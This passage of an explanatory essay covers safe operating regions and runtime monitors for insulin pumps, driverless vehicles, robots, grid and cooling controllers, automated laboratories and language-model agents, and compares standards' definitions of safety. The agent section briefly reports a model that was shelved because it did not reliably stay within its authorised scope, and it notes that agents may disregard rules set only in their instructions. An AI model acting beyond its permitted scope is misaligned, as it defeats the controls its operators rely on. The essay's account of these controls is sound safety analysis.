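*Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that adjusts to the patient. The paper divides the state space into a safe region, a hazardous region and, between them, a "possibly hazardous" region. From there, at least one command can return the patient to safety, and without such a command the patient will move into the hazardous region. The carriage at 90 m and 4 m/s was in a similar position, because it could stop in time only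 if someone braked.

The monitor checks each command from the controller before it reaches the pump, using 12 rules based on the glucose level, the insulin on board and their rates of change. One rule forbids the controller from reducing the dose when glucose is above target and rising while the insulin on board is below a threshold β and falling. Another forbids it from increasing the dose when glucose is below target and falling while the insulin on board is above a different threshold and rising. The form of the rules comes from medical knowledge, but most of the thresholds have to come from data.

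To obtain the data, Zhou and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into the controller's software in a simulator, for instance by freezing a value or setting it to its maximum. They ran 882 such simulations per patient, each covering about 12 hours, and collected the ones that ended in a hazard. For a rule that applies when some quantity μ is at least β, they then minimised the gap

r = μ − β, subject to r ≥ 0,

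across the hazardous runs. The condition r ≥ 0 keeps every one of those runs within the rule's reach, and making r small keeps the rule from forbidding more commands than it has to.

Without a monitor, the faults led to a hazard in 33.9 per cent of runs across ten simulated patients, but the rate varied by patient from 6.7 to 92.4 per cent. Zhou and colleagues also compared personal thresholds with thresholds learned from other patients. In the three patients for whom they give figures, the thresholds learned from others missed 21 to 28 per cent of hazards, while the personal ones missed at most 2 per cent. False-alarm rates were below 1 per cent for both.

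A monitor based on general medical guidelines did much worse. Its rules included a fixed glucose range of 70 to 180. It missed 32 per cent of hazards in one simulator and had a false-alarm rate of 99 per cent in a second, which used different patients and a different controller.

Detecting a hazard did not always mean preventing it. With a simple corrective rule, the personalised monitor prevented 54 per cent of the hazards and caused eight new ones through false alarms. It gave about two hours' warning on average, but a pump can't remove insulin that the patient has already received.

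These results all come from simulations in which the patients ate no meals and took no exercise. They are good evidence that the safe region differs between patients, but they don't show how it changes with a patient's activity. Exercise usually lowers glucose, so a dose that is safe for someone asleep may be too large for the same person while cycling. A monitor for daily life would need some way to detect whether the patient is asleep or exercising.

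### The operational design domain

A road vehicle operates in far more settings than a pump does, so its manufacturer cannot list a safe region for each one. Instead, the manufacturer states the settings it designed the vehicle for, which are called the vehicle's *operational design domain* (ODD). ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, defines the ODD as the "specific conditions under which the system is designed to function" (cited in Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*).

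An operational design domain (ODD) typically lists road types, geographical areas, weather, times of day and a range of speeds. Each entry creates requirements that the designers must meet. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, point out that if the domain includes night-time, the vehicle's sensors must detect and correctly classify objects in poor light. If it includes cities, the vehicle must apply the local rules of the road.

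Most of these entries describe the vehicle's surroundings, whereas a safe operating region describes the vehicle's own state, such as its speed and its position in the lane. If W is the set of surroundings in the ODD, the designers intend the vehicle to run only when

w ∈ W and x ∈ R(w).

Either condition can hold without the other. A car speeding towards a wall on a dry road at noon may be within its ODD, and a car parked in a snowstorm may be outside its ODD and in no danger. The collider's admissible region also depends on which protective functions are available, not only on the beam, but its operators can repair a beam dump. A vehicle cannot control the rain, so no control rule can make W an invariant set.

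Suppose a car must always be able to stop within the distance d that its sensors can see. If its brakes can slow it by a metres per second each second, and we ignore reaction time, its speed v must satisfy

v² ≤ 2 · a · d.

On a dry road with a = 6 and d = 60, the highest safe speed is 26.8 m/s, or about 97 km/h. In a downpour that halves both the braking and the visibility, it is 13.4 m/s, or 48 km/h. A car travelling at 20 m/s when the downpour starts is now outside its safe region, although its own state has not changed. It needs 67 m to stop, and visibility is only 30 m. Even if it brakes at once, it will take 2.2 seconds to slow to a safe speed, and it may be unable to avoid an obstacle that appears in the meantime.

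### Who has to notice?

A human driver normally judges whether the conditions are suitable. Thieme and colleagues expect highly automated vehicles to do this themselves. If a vehicle drives without human help inside its domain and heavy rain blinds its sensors, it should detect the problem and stop safely. With less automation, a person on board or in a control centre may have to notice the problem and take over.

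People are often poor at supervising automated systems. Watching a system work well for long periods makes them inattentive, and the system may hand over control too late. Someone supervising a ship from the shore also misses sounds and movements that a crew on board would notice. In the first recorded pedestrian death involving an automated vehicle, in 2018, the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash, while the driver was looking at her phone.

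Koopman and Widen argue that removing the driver changes what a safety claim has to cover. Engineers have traditionally claimed that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment, and relied on a human operator to keep it there. A pilot, for example, is supposed to avoid extreme weather. If nobody is in charge of a vehicle, a claim restricted to its operational design domain (ODD) doesn't cover what happens when the vehicle leaves that domain. Without a human operator, the job of enforcing the domain falls by default to the vehicle.

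Koopman and Widen argue that enforcement has two parts. The vehicle should avoid leaving its domain, which may include refusing to start a trip. It must also respond acceptably when something forces it out at short notice, such as sudden heavy rain on a day with a sunny forecast. They would therefore remove the restriction to a given environment from the definition of a *safety case*, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Developers could still assign enforcement to a human operator where appropriate, but would have to state and defend that choice.

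Koopman and Widen require a vehicle to respond acceptably when it cannot drive well, so its manufacturer need not show that it can drive well in every environment. That response depends on the vehicle detecting that something is wrong, which they consider harder than carrying out the stop. If a machine-learning system has seen too few people in yellow clothing during training, it may fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person. It would then have no indication that it had left its ODD. Listing conditions such as rain and darkness in the ODD does not help with those that nobody thought to include.

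Detecting that a system has left its domain is not enough either. Ariane 5's inertial reference system detected an out-of-range value and shut down, which was the wrong response. The Inquiry Board recommended that such a unit keep sending its best estimates instead. Stopping a road vehicle can also be wrong, as when robotaxis stop in the road and block emergency services. Designers have to decide on an acceptable response to each way of leaving the domain.

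### A safe region that follows the road

If a manufacturer wants one fixed region that is safe everywhere in the ODD, it has to use the states that are safe in all of its settings:

R_fixed = the intersection of R(w) over every w in W.

A vehicle limited to speeds that are safe in a downpour would drive more slowly than it needs to in sunshine. But if it can measure w as it drives, it can ignore settings that it won't meet in the next few seconds.

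Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, applied this idea to a small delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of a path along a pavement. The robot's state is its distance from the path and the angle between its heading and the path's direction. The setting w is the path's *curvature* (one divided by the radius of the bend). A robot that drives straight on for 1 m ends up 0.38 m from the path at a curvature of 0.9 per metre, but only 0.10 m away at 0.2 per metre. A robot already 0.7 m off course may therefore have time to recover in a gentle bend but not in a sharp one.

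The robot has a fast main controller that nobody has proved safe, and simpler recovery controllers that can steer it back to the path. A state is in the safe region if a recovery controller can bring the robot back without ever letting it stray more than 1 m. Jäger and colleagues do most of the work before the robot sets out:

1. They calculate a small area around the path in which the robot's errors are certain to shrink at any curvature from −0.95 to 0.95 per metre, where the sign distinguishes left from right bends.
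2. They divide this range of curvatures into narrow bands and the state space into cells.
3. For each band and cell, a computer calculates bounds on every path that the robot could follow. The cell counts as safe if all these paths stay within 1 m and reach the small area within 3.5 seconds.
4. If a cell fails, the computer splits it into smaller cells and tries again, up to a set number of times.

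This takes about 100 minutes on a laptop for each recovery controller. While driving, the robot estimates the path's curvature by fitting a circle to nearby points on it. It selects the bands it may meet during a recovery and takes the intersection of their safe cells. It then predicts where the main controller's command will take it. If the predicted state is in the intersection for at least one recovery controller, the robot carries out the command. Otherwise, a recovery controller takes over.

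The team tested the method with two recovery controllers, a slower one with a larger safe region and a faster one with a smaller region. In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, they reversed the robot's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs. The robot never strayed more than 0.982 m, even though it looked only one control step, or 0.05 seconds, ahead.

The guarantee did not hold under more realistic conditions. In a simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, the robot broke the 1 m limit whenever it looked 0.25 seconds ahead or less, and it strayed by up to 3.3 m when it looked only one step ahead. Looking 0.5 seconds ahead was enough in the simulator but not always on the real robot, which reached 1.11 m when it could switch between both recovery controllers. The robot stayed within the limit in every test only when it looked 0.75 seconds ahead, with a largest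 deviation of 0.68 m. The longer prediction provides a margin for what the equations leave out, and the team had to find its size by experiment.

The researchers also let a neural network, trained to imitate a human operator, steer the robot around an outdoor track. With a 0.6-second prediction, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path in three runs, and a recovery controller took over about once per run, for roughly a second. This count excludes interventions at the start and end of the track, which came from breaks in the planned path. Checking a command took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, within a control step of 50 milliseconds.

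A fixed region for all curvatures is the intersection of the regions for each curvature, so the region for the current curvature is at least as large. It is less clear how much this helps in practice, because the tests compared recovery controllers with one another and not with a robot that used a fixed region. The method also relies on a good estimate of w. Fitting the circle to many points filters out noise but can make a sharp turn look gentler than it is, in which case the robot would use a region that is too large. No precomputed region applies to bends sharper than 0.95 per metre, so the robot still has an operational design domain and needs an acceptable response when it leaves that domain.

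### Four systems compared

For each system, the last column lists things that can make a familiar reading unsafe.

| System | State variables | Harm counted | Who sets the limits | What shifts them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 kV grid | Voltage, frequency, power flows, which equipment is connected | Loss of supply, damage to equipment | Regulators and grid operators for the grid; plant owners, under grid rules, for generator protection | National rules, generators' disconnection settings, how quickly operators can correct the voltage |
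| Insulin pump | Blood glucose, insulin on board, and their rates of change | Injury or death from too much or too little glucose | Clinicians and device designers, with thresholds from patient data | The patient's response to insulin, food, exercise |
| Road vehicle | Position, heading, speed | Injury and, in some standards, damage to property or the environment | Manufacturers and traffic authorities | Weather, light, road surface, curvature |
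| Rocket guidance | Orientation, velocity, values stored in the software | Loss of the rocket and its mission | Project partners, through the specification and the software design | Changes to the software; a new trajectory can cross limits that have not moved |

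## How is a safe region set for a system that uses AI?

A power grid or a cooling plant has limits on its voltages or temperatures whether or not it uses AI. Engineers who install a controller that learns from data don't have to define a new safe region, but they need a way to keep the controller within the existing one. For some robots, nobody can write the region as a list of inequalities, so a computer has to learn it from examples. For software agents that run on language models, the limits mostly concern what the agents may read, use or change.

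### Average limits and limits at every step

Many learned controllers for grids and plants come from *reinforcement learning*. A program tries commands, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each one. It adjusts its control rule to raise the total reward it can expect. This procedure does not forbid any state, so a rule that saves a lot of energy on most days but overheats the plant one day can still have the highest expected total.

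Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* that limits on commands are easy to enforce, because the designer can leave forbidden commands out of the program's choices. Limits on the resulting states are much harder to enforce, because the next state also depends on the physics of the grid. They describe several ways to write a limit on states. In the table, C_t is 1 if the system breaks the limit at time step t and 0 if it doesn't, and an *episode* is one run of the system, such as a day. The allowances of 0.01 and 0.99 are invented.

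| Form of the limit | Condition | What it permits in 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | C_t = 0 for every t | No breaches |
| On the average | E[Σ C_t] ≤ 0.01 | About 10 breaches, in ten episodes or all in one |
| On the probability | P[Σ C_t = 0] ≥ 0.99 | About 10 episodes with breaches, and any number of breaches in each |

Many programs also *discount* the future, which means they weight whatever happens at step t by γ^t, where γ is slightly less than 1. With γ = 0.99, a breach at step 200 counts 13 per cent as much as one at the start.

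A limit on an average can also allow a large breach. Su and colleagues describe a method that measures how far each voltage strays outside a band of 5 per cent either side of its nominal value. Suppose the average excess at one point in the grid may be at most 0.1 per cent of nominal over 100 steps. The controller could keep the voltage within the band for 99 steps and let it reach 115 per cent of nominal on the other. On a 400 kV line that is 460 kV, above the 435 or 440 kV at which generators could disconnect in Spain. Su and colleagues accept averages for tasks such as scheduling loads, where a brief deviation does little harm, but most limits in a power system have to hold at every instant.

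The method determines which kind of limit the controller keeps to. The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward for each breach, and the *Lagrangian* method keeps raising the penalty while breaches exceed the allowance. Su and colleagues class both as methods that encourage compliance but can't guarantee it. Methods that correct or replace a command before it reaches the grid, as the safety filter did for the carriage, can guarantee compliance in theory. The real grid may differ from the simulator, however, so the guarantee may not hold in practice.

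The correction may also rely on a learned estimate. In *Make Safe Decisions in Power System*, Bi, Zhu and colleagues (2024) train a controller to decide how much demand to disconnect after a fault to prevent voltage collapse. A neural network estimates the margin each proposed action would leave, defined as the distance from the grid's operating point to the boundary of its secure region. If the action looks insecure, the program shifts it in the direction that raises the estimate fastest, until the estimate is acceptable. Bi and colleagues give a proof for the correction, but the correction depends on the network's estimate. If that estimate is too high, the program may disconnect too little demand.

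In simulation, learned controllers differ widely in how well they keep voltage within limits. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of test problems for learned grid controllers, counts the points in a local network that are outside 94 to 106 per cent of nominal voltage at each step. With no control, the average is 0.21. PPO, a common learning method, reduces it to 0.00033, or about one breach in 3,000 steps, and cuts energy losses by 34 per cent. SAC, another learning method, cuts losses by 21 per cent but leaves 0.055 breaches per step. A Lagrangian version of PPO, which takes the limit into account during training, has a heavier tail of breaches than plain PPO.

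How far a system exceeds its limits matters as well as how often. In *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026), a learned controller broke the voltage limits in 0.05 per cent of test instances, with a largest reported deviation of 0.4 per cent of nominal. The test covered 192 hours of operation, so the breaches totalled about six minutes if every instance represents the same length of time.

A low breach rate during training may also result from human supervision. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) counts breaches after humans have corrected the controller's actions. The paper therefore presents its training results as evidence of safer training and does not claim they show that the controller is safe on its own.

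### Two thousand hours in a data centre

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) reports that learned controllers are still little used in real power grids, and that a rule trained on one grid often fails on another. There is more evidence from cooling systems, partly because they respond slowly and a mistake is less likely to spread across a country.

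Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested a learned controller in a large commercial data centre. Cooling units blow cold air into aisles between rows of servers. In a room with 11 units, the controller sets a fan speed and a valve opening for each unit, 22 values in all. It bases these settings on about 80 variables, recorded every 2 to 5 minutes. The controller learned from past records because experimenting freely on a working data centre would be too risky.

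The limits are a maximum temperature in the cold aisles and another for the air leaving each cooling unit, which the team set after consulting engineers on site. Both enter the reward as penalties. If the air is d degrees above its threshold, the penalty is proportional to

ln(1 + e^d).

The penalty is 0.007 at 5 degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold, and 5.0 at 5 degrees above it. It rises smoothly, so the reward function doesn't forbid crossing the threshold. The reward function also gives the controller a strong reason to slow the fans, because their power use is proportional to the cube of their speed. Slowing a fan by 10 per cent saves 27 per cent of its power. Whether the controller stays below the threshold depends on how the designers weight energy against temperature.

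In 2,000 hours of experiments, the controller saved 14 to 21 per cent of the cooling system's energy without breaking a safety or operating limit. If each hour were an independent trial, this would give 95 per cent confidence that breaches occur in fewer than 0.15 per cent of hours, or about 13 hours a year. But neighbouring hours are similar, so the evidence is weaker than that. The experiments are still good evidence that the controller works well in ordinary conditions, but they may not have included the hottest day of a decade or the failure of several cooling units at once.

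According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), researchers working with the company Trane Technologies reported trials of a learned controller in two commercial buildings in 2022. The learned controller recommended settings, and the existing controllers carried them out. The designers could guarantee limits on the learned controller's actions by construction, but they could only predict future sensor readings. If no action looked safe, the learned controller returned control to the building's standard operating sequence.

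Process plants have begun to use learned controllers too. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several AI agents from Yokogawa control the removal of acid gases from natural gas. OGN's *Aramco, Yokogawa deploy AI agents at gas plant* reports that the companies trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in phases, and connected them to the plant's control system for safety. Cook (2025) reports savings of 10 to 15 per cent in steam and in amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, and about 5 per cent in electricity. These savings don't show how close the plant came to its pressure or temperature limits. For data centres, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) likewise finds that evidence from deployment lags behind the sophistication of the algorithms.

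### Checking every command in an automated laboratory

In a *self-driving laboratory*, an AI system plans experiments and robots carry them out. The planner is often a language model, which can write a command that is valid code but would cause an explosion. *Safe-SDL*, a framework published in February 2026, proposes turning the laboratory's rules into constraints and checking every command against them.

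Each rule in the framework has the form c_i(x) ≤ 0, like the limits on the power transistor, and the resulting region is called the "operational design domain", a term from the automotive industry. The rules cover maximum temperatures and pressures, chemicals that must not mix, zones that robot arms must avoid, and the order of steps. Some are yes-or-no rules, so for two incompatible chemicals, c might be 1 if they are in the same vessel and −1 if they aren't. Such a function has no slope, so a control barrier function can't give early warning, and the software has to catch the mistake before the robot moves.

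The checking procedure, CRUTD, is modeled on database transactions, which either complete fully or have no effect. In the paper's main example, the planner proposes adding a catalyst to a reactor.

1. *Create*: The planner submits a command to add all the catalyst at once, and the software logs the request.
2. *Read*: The software reserves the reactor so that no other process can change it, and records the current sensor readings.
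3. *Undergo*: A simulation follows the whole path, including the states before the final one. It predicts a peak of 300 °C, more than the reactor's cooling can handle.
4. *Test*: The software compares the simulated path with the limits and rejects the command. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the new command passes.
5. *Do*: The robot carries out the command while sensors compare the reactor with the simulation. A large difference stops the operation.
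6. *Confirm*: The software checks that the reactor has reached the intended state, then releases it for other work.

A made-up heat balance shows why slow addition helps. Suppose the whole reaction would warm the mixture by 280 °C if no heat escaped, and the cooling can remove 15 °C a minute. If everything reacts within a minute, the temperature rises by about 265 °C. If the reaction is spread evenly over 30 minutes, it produces only 9.3 °C of heating a minute, which the cooling can remove. But this works only if the chemical reacts about as fast as the robot adds it. If the reaction starts late, unreacted material builds up in the vessel and may react all at once. A simulation that assumes an immediate reaction would still approve the command.

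During the *Do* step, a barrier-function filter also corrects the commands to heaters, pumps and motors. The mathematical guarantee in *Safe-SDL* comes from existing theory about barrier functions and depends on the same three assumptions as the carriage's filter.

Some available command must always satisfy the barrier conditions, which is harder to ensure with several limits than with one. For example, a vessel might be almost full and almost too hot, and adding cold solvent might be the only way to cool it. The temperature limit then requires more solvent but the level limit forbids it, so no command satisfies both. *Safe-SDL* writes all the barrier conditions into one optimisation problem without proving that the problem always has a solution. Designers of a real laboratory would have to prove this for their own equipment, and might need to keep enough space in the vessel for the solvent.

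The paper includes no experiment measuring how many dangerous commands the framework's checks stop. It calls the catalyst case a documented intervention but presents no measurements from it, and it leaves deployment results to later versions. It also describes existing laboratory systems that use parts of the design, such as human approval before the robots act, but the complete combination of constraints, simulation, filter and CRUTD is still a proposal.

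*LabSafety Bench* (2024) tests language models, some of which also accept images, on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios. None of the 19 models scored above 70 per cent at identifying the hazards in the scenarios. This is a good reason to check a planner's commands, but it is not evidence that any particular check works. Newer models may score higher, but even a planner that recognised every hazard in the benchmark could misjudge the cooling capacity of a particular reactor.

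*Safe-SDL* also proposes giving a laboratory more autonomy as it accumulates operations without incident, typically hundreds of them. As with simulated runs of a plant, even 299 consecutive successes would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to one in a hundred. That rate may be acceptable for moving samples between trays, but it would be far too high for a reaction that could explode.

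### When the recorded state is wrong

Each of these checks depends on the software's record of the system's state. *Safe-SDL* describes a case where an AI-directed synthesis produced an unwanted by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The mass spectrometer couldn't tell them apart, so the system continued to the next reactions with the wrong material. The experiment failed, but the same kind of mistake could make a later step dangerous, even if its command passed every check. The remedy was a second instrument that measures a different property.

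The record can also go out of date between the planner's decision and the machine's action. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language-model planner that decides to restart a conveyor belt. The decision takes about a second and may then wait for a person to confirm it. Meanwhile, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The restart command is still well formed, but it is now dangerous.

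D'Agati and colleagues attach to each command the conditions it depends on and the length of time it remains valid. They then compare places to check those conditions. A check against a copy of the machine's state always left a gap, so it could miss a pause that came between a few and just over 100 milliseconds after the command. Only a check inside the controller that owns the state, made at the moment the controller acts, closed the gap.

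An overly broad check rejects valid commands. When any change in the plant cancelled a pending command, unrelated updates could cancel every valid command. Checking only the conditions that each command depends on avoided this. D'Agati and colleagues say that their check is narrower than physical safety, since it only confirms that the stated conditions still hold. It doesn't cover whether someone is standing on the conveyor, for example, unless that was listed as a condition.

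### Regions learned from examples

A kitchen robot should keep a hot pan away from a child, but nobody can write that as an inequality in the brightness values of a camera image. Instead, people can label many images as safe or unsafe, and a computer can fit a function g(x) that estimates the probability that a new image is safe. The learned region is then

{ x : g(x) ≥ p },

where p is a threshold that the designer picks. Raising p makes the region smaller, so the robot accepts fewer dangerous situations and refuses more harmless ones.

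Suppose 200 of 10,000 possible actions are dangerous, and the function correctly identifies 95 per cent of the dangerous actions and 95 per cent of the harmless ones. It accepts 10 dangerous actions and 9,310 harmless ones, so only about 0.1 per cent of the accepted actions are dangerous. This figure applies to an action chosen at random, but a robot usually chooses the action that finishes the job fastest. If the dangerous actions tend to be the fastest, and the robot picks the fastest of 50 accepted ones, the chance that it picks a dangerous one is about 5 per cent, a risk that testing the function on random examples would not reveal.

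The labels may be wrong or too few. An artificial pancreas may need its user to announce meals, and someone who forgets can receive too little insulin. Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, train a classifier to recognise unannounced meals from glucose and insulin records converted into images. Only five patients had enough data, with 55 snacks between them. The researchers made 1,555 images of each class from these snacks, or about 28 per snack. Images from the same snack are closely related, so they contain much less information than images from 1,555 separate snacks would. The "no meal" images come from the period 2 to 4.5 hours after a snack, when a slow-digesting snack could still affect glucose.

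A simulator can supply many more labels. Zhou, Oguz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Low-dimensional Representation of a Safe Region for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use one for systems with many state variables, such as a four-rotor drone. They start the simulated system in many states and record whether a corrective controller can bring it back to a known safe state. A computer then compresses each state into two or three numbers and estimates the probability that a state with those numbers is safe. The learning program may act freely while this probability is above a threshold; otherwise, the corrective controller takes over.

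The compression adds its own error, because a safe and an unsafe state can end up with the same numbers. Suppose an engineer compresses the carriage's state to its position alone. At 95 m, the carriage can stop in time only from speeds up to 4.47 m/s. If speeds from 0 to 20 m/s are equally likely, the estimated probability of safety there is 22 per cent. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the learned region ends at 19 m. It wrongly includes a carriage at 18 m travelling at 19 m/s, which needs 90 m to stop and has only 82 m, and wrongly excludes a stationary carriage at 50 m. If the computer instead found the carriage's reserve, 100 − p − v²/4, that one number would separate all the safe states from the unsafe ones.

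The simulator's equations also differ from the real system, so Zhou and his co-authors update the region with data from the real system as it runs. These data are scarcer than simulated data, and they are most useful near the boundary, where collecting them is most dangerous.

The range of a model's training data can include dangerous states, so it does not define a safe region, although designers sometimes treat it as one. A model's predictions are more reliable within that range, but it may reliably predict that something bad will happen. For example, records of the Spanish grid from April 2025 would include the minutes before the blackout, and a model trained on them could accurately predict those unsafe states.

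Many safe states are also missing from the data. Zhan and colleagues' records covered only a narrow part of the possible states and commands, because they came from conventional controllers that ran the data centre cautiously. A learned controller that stayed within that part could save little energy. But outside it, a reinforcement-learning program can greatly overestimate the value of a command, because the data contain no results to correct the estimate. Zhan and colleagues limit how far the controller may depart from the data, and add a symmetry from physics to help it predict unfamiliar states. These measures reduce the error but do not show exactly where the predictions stop being reliable.

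### What may an AI agent do?

A language-model agent carries out tasks by using software tools. Suppose a company uses one to pay invoices. The agent is allowed to read the invoice folder, email staff, and pay approved suppliers up to £1,000 at a time. The payment software carries out an action a only if a is in P, the set of permitted combinations of tool, data and target.

These are mostly permitted limits, with few design limits behind them. The company chose the £1,000 ceiling to bound its loss from a single mistake. Unlike a temperature limit, which marks roughly where a lining begins to fail, the ceiling does not mark where payments become harmful. A payment of £990 to a fraudster does more damage than one of £1,010 to a real supplier. The ceiling keeps total losses low only if mistakes are rare, since 50 wrong payments of £900 come to £45,000 without breaking the rule. The company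 can add a running total of payments to the state, as with the count of machine starts, and limit that too.

Unlike an amount of money, most permissions have no measurable distance to a limit. As the carriage approaches the end of the track, its reserve shrinks, so a filter can brake early and gently. An agent that may email only staff doesn't gradually approach an outsider's address. The software can only allow or block the email, and no reading would warn of a breach an hour ahead.

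The agent's state is also hard to use. A developer could in principle record everything that determines the model's next output, including its parameters, all the text it has received and any random numbers. But no simple formula predicts from this record what the agent will do over the next hundred steps. The record also leaves out the databases, files and people that the agent affects, which can change while it is working. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the instructions, tools and data around a model shape its behaviour so strongly that nobody can assess its safety separately from them.

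Even a known action may have unknown consequences. Deleting a file can be harmless or disastrous, depending on whether another copy exists. Engineers can calculate how a valve setting will affect a reactor's temperature, but they have no equation for the harm an email will cause. There is often no equivalent of a backup manoeuvre either. A company can cut off the agent's access and restore deleted files from copies, but it can't undo the disclosure of a confidential message once someone has read it.

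Permissions have an advantage over temperature limits. They concern the agent's own actions, so software outside the model can enforce them, as the building controllers did with their action limits. If the agent has no connection to the bank, it can't make a payment, however unusual its instructions are. This guarantee holds only if the enforcing software works and the agent can't change its own permissions. It doesn't cover a rule that appears only in the agent's instructions, because the model may not follow it. According to Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026 after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

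### Safety claims with stated limits

Developers can use such limits in a safety case by claiming only that the agent is safe under certain conditions. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments, and sort the claims into types. Applied to the invoice agent, some of them would look like this:

| Type of claim | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | The agent is acceptably safe when authorised staff use it on internal invoices | Unacceptable harm under those conditions |
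| Envelope-constrained | The agent is safe within tested conditions, and stops or calls a person when it leaves them | Unacceptable harm under those conditions, or a failure to notice leaving them |
| Access-limited | The agent cannot connect to the internet | Any working connection |
| Goal-limited | The agent does not start tasks without human instruction | One task that it starts by itself |

The evidence needed depends on the claim. An inspector can check whether the agent has internet access by examining the network settings. The goal-limited claim depends on the model's own behaviour, so it needs tests in which people deliberately try to make the model violate it. Lee and colleagues make the same distinction for refusals. The developer is relying on a control if a filter outside the model blocks a request, and on the model's training if the model itself declines.

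A constrained claim can be true of an agent that does a lot of harm outside the stated conditions. Suppose an agent does a million tasks. 99 per cent meet the conditions, and one in 100,000 of those causes harm. The other 1 per cent don't meet them, and one in 100 of those causes harm. About 10 tasks inside the conditions and 100 outside them would then cause harm, so the claim would be accurate for the first group, but most of the harm would come from the second. Koopman and Widen raise the same difficulty for driverless vehicles. An envelope-constrained claim partly addresses it by including what happens at the boundary.

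The developer has to monitor the agent in use to support that wider claim. Lee and colleagues find that at most about 10 per cent of the studies link safety claims to monitoring and decisions after deployment, and that many comparative claims, such as "no worse than the previous version", don't establish that the earlier system was safe enough.

A limit-bound claim also applies to a particular version of the model. The owner of the South Texas reactors knows when their fuel changes, but a company that rents a language model may receive an update without notice. The model's permissions would still block the same actions after the update, but tests of the old model's behavior would not be enough to support claims about the new one. Lee and colleagues therefore want each safety case to state which changes require new evidence, including updates to the model, new tools and different users.

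## What do different fields mean by "safety"?

A developer who claims that an invoice agent is "acceptably safe" has to pick one of several meanings of "safe". Standards for cars, weapons, reactors, chemical plants and software each define the word, and researchers have added other definitions. The standards differ on which harms count and to whom or what, how much risk is too much, and whether the definition applies only under stated conditions.

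### Eight definitions

Three of the standards apply to driverless cars, and Koopman and Widen set out how each builds its definition of safety. ISO 26262, which deals with faults in vehicle electronics, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Harm means physical injury or damage to people. A hazard must come from *malfunctioning behaviour*, meaning a failure or other departure from what the designers intended.

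ISO 21448 keeps this meaning of safety and extends it to hazards that arise when nothing has failed. A working camera may still be unable to detect a pedestrian at dusk, or the specification may leave out a situation that occurs on real roads.

Under UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, a vehicle is safe if the risk that remains after all precautions is acceptable "as defined by the safety case". Whoever writes the safety case therefore decides what "safe" means for that vehicle and has to justify that definition. UL 4600 also counts harm to animals, property and the environment.

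ISO/IEC's guide for standards committees covers products of every kind. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, according to *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026), a paper on how to translate "safety" into Chinese.

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a military standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, defines safety without such a qualifier, as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property, or the environment.

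The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines safety for nuclear plants as achieving proper operating conditions, preventing accidents and mitigating their consequences, which together protect workers, the public and the environment from "undue radiation hazards" (quoted in *Nuclear Safety*, a reference page on reactors).

Chemical engineers and software engineers define safety in almost the same words. AIChE defines it as the expectation that a system does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, economics or the environment. ISO 25010, a software quality standard, uses "degree" instead of "expectation" and "property" instead of "economics", and adds "health".

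| Definition | Harm that counts | Who or what may suffer it | Threshold | Stated conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Physical injury or damage | People | "Unreasonable" risk, by society's moral standards | Malfunctions only |
| ISO 21448 | Physical injury or damage | People | The same | Shortcomings of a vehicle that has not failed, within its operational design domain |
| UL 4600 | Injury, death, damage | People, animals, property, environment | Set in the safety case | A given application and environment |
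| ISO/IEC guide | Injury, damage | People, property, environment | Risk that is "not tolerable" | None |
| Department of Defense | Death, injury, illness, damage, loss | People, equipment, property, environment | None in the definition | None |
| IAEA, in *Nuclear Safety* | Radiation hazards | Workers, the public, the environment | "Undue" hazards | Proper operating conditions are part of safety |
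| AIChE | Being endangered | Human life, economics, environment | None | Defined conditions |
| ISO 25010 | Being endangered | Human life, health, property, environment | None, but safety has degrees | Defined conditions |

Whether the transistor that burns out harmlessly inside a closed metal box counts as a safety failure depends on the third column. It doesn't count under ISO 26262, because nobody is hurt, but it does under the military standard, which includes damage to equipment. In that standard, a loss below $100,000 falls into the lowest severity category, and the highest category includes both deaths and losses of $10 million or more.

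The IAEA's definition comes closest to the idea of a safe operating region. Under it, a reactor that leaves its proper operating conditions has lost part of its safety, even if no radiation escapes. In the other definitions, limits are a means of achieving safety rather than part of it, although ISO 25010 includes them in one of its five components of safety. That component is the degree to which a product keeps its operation within safe parameters or states when it meets a hazard.

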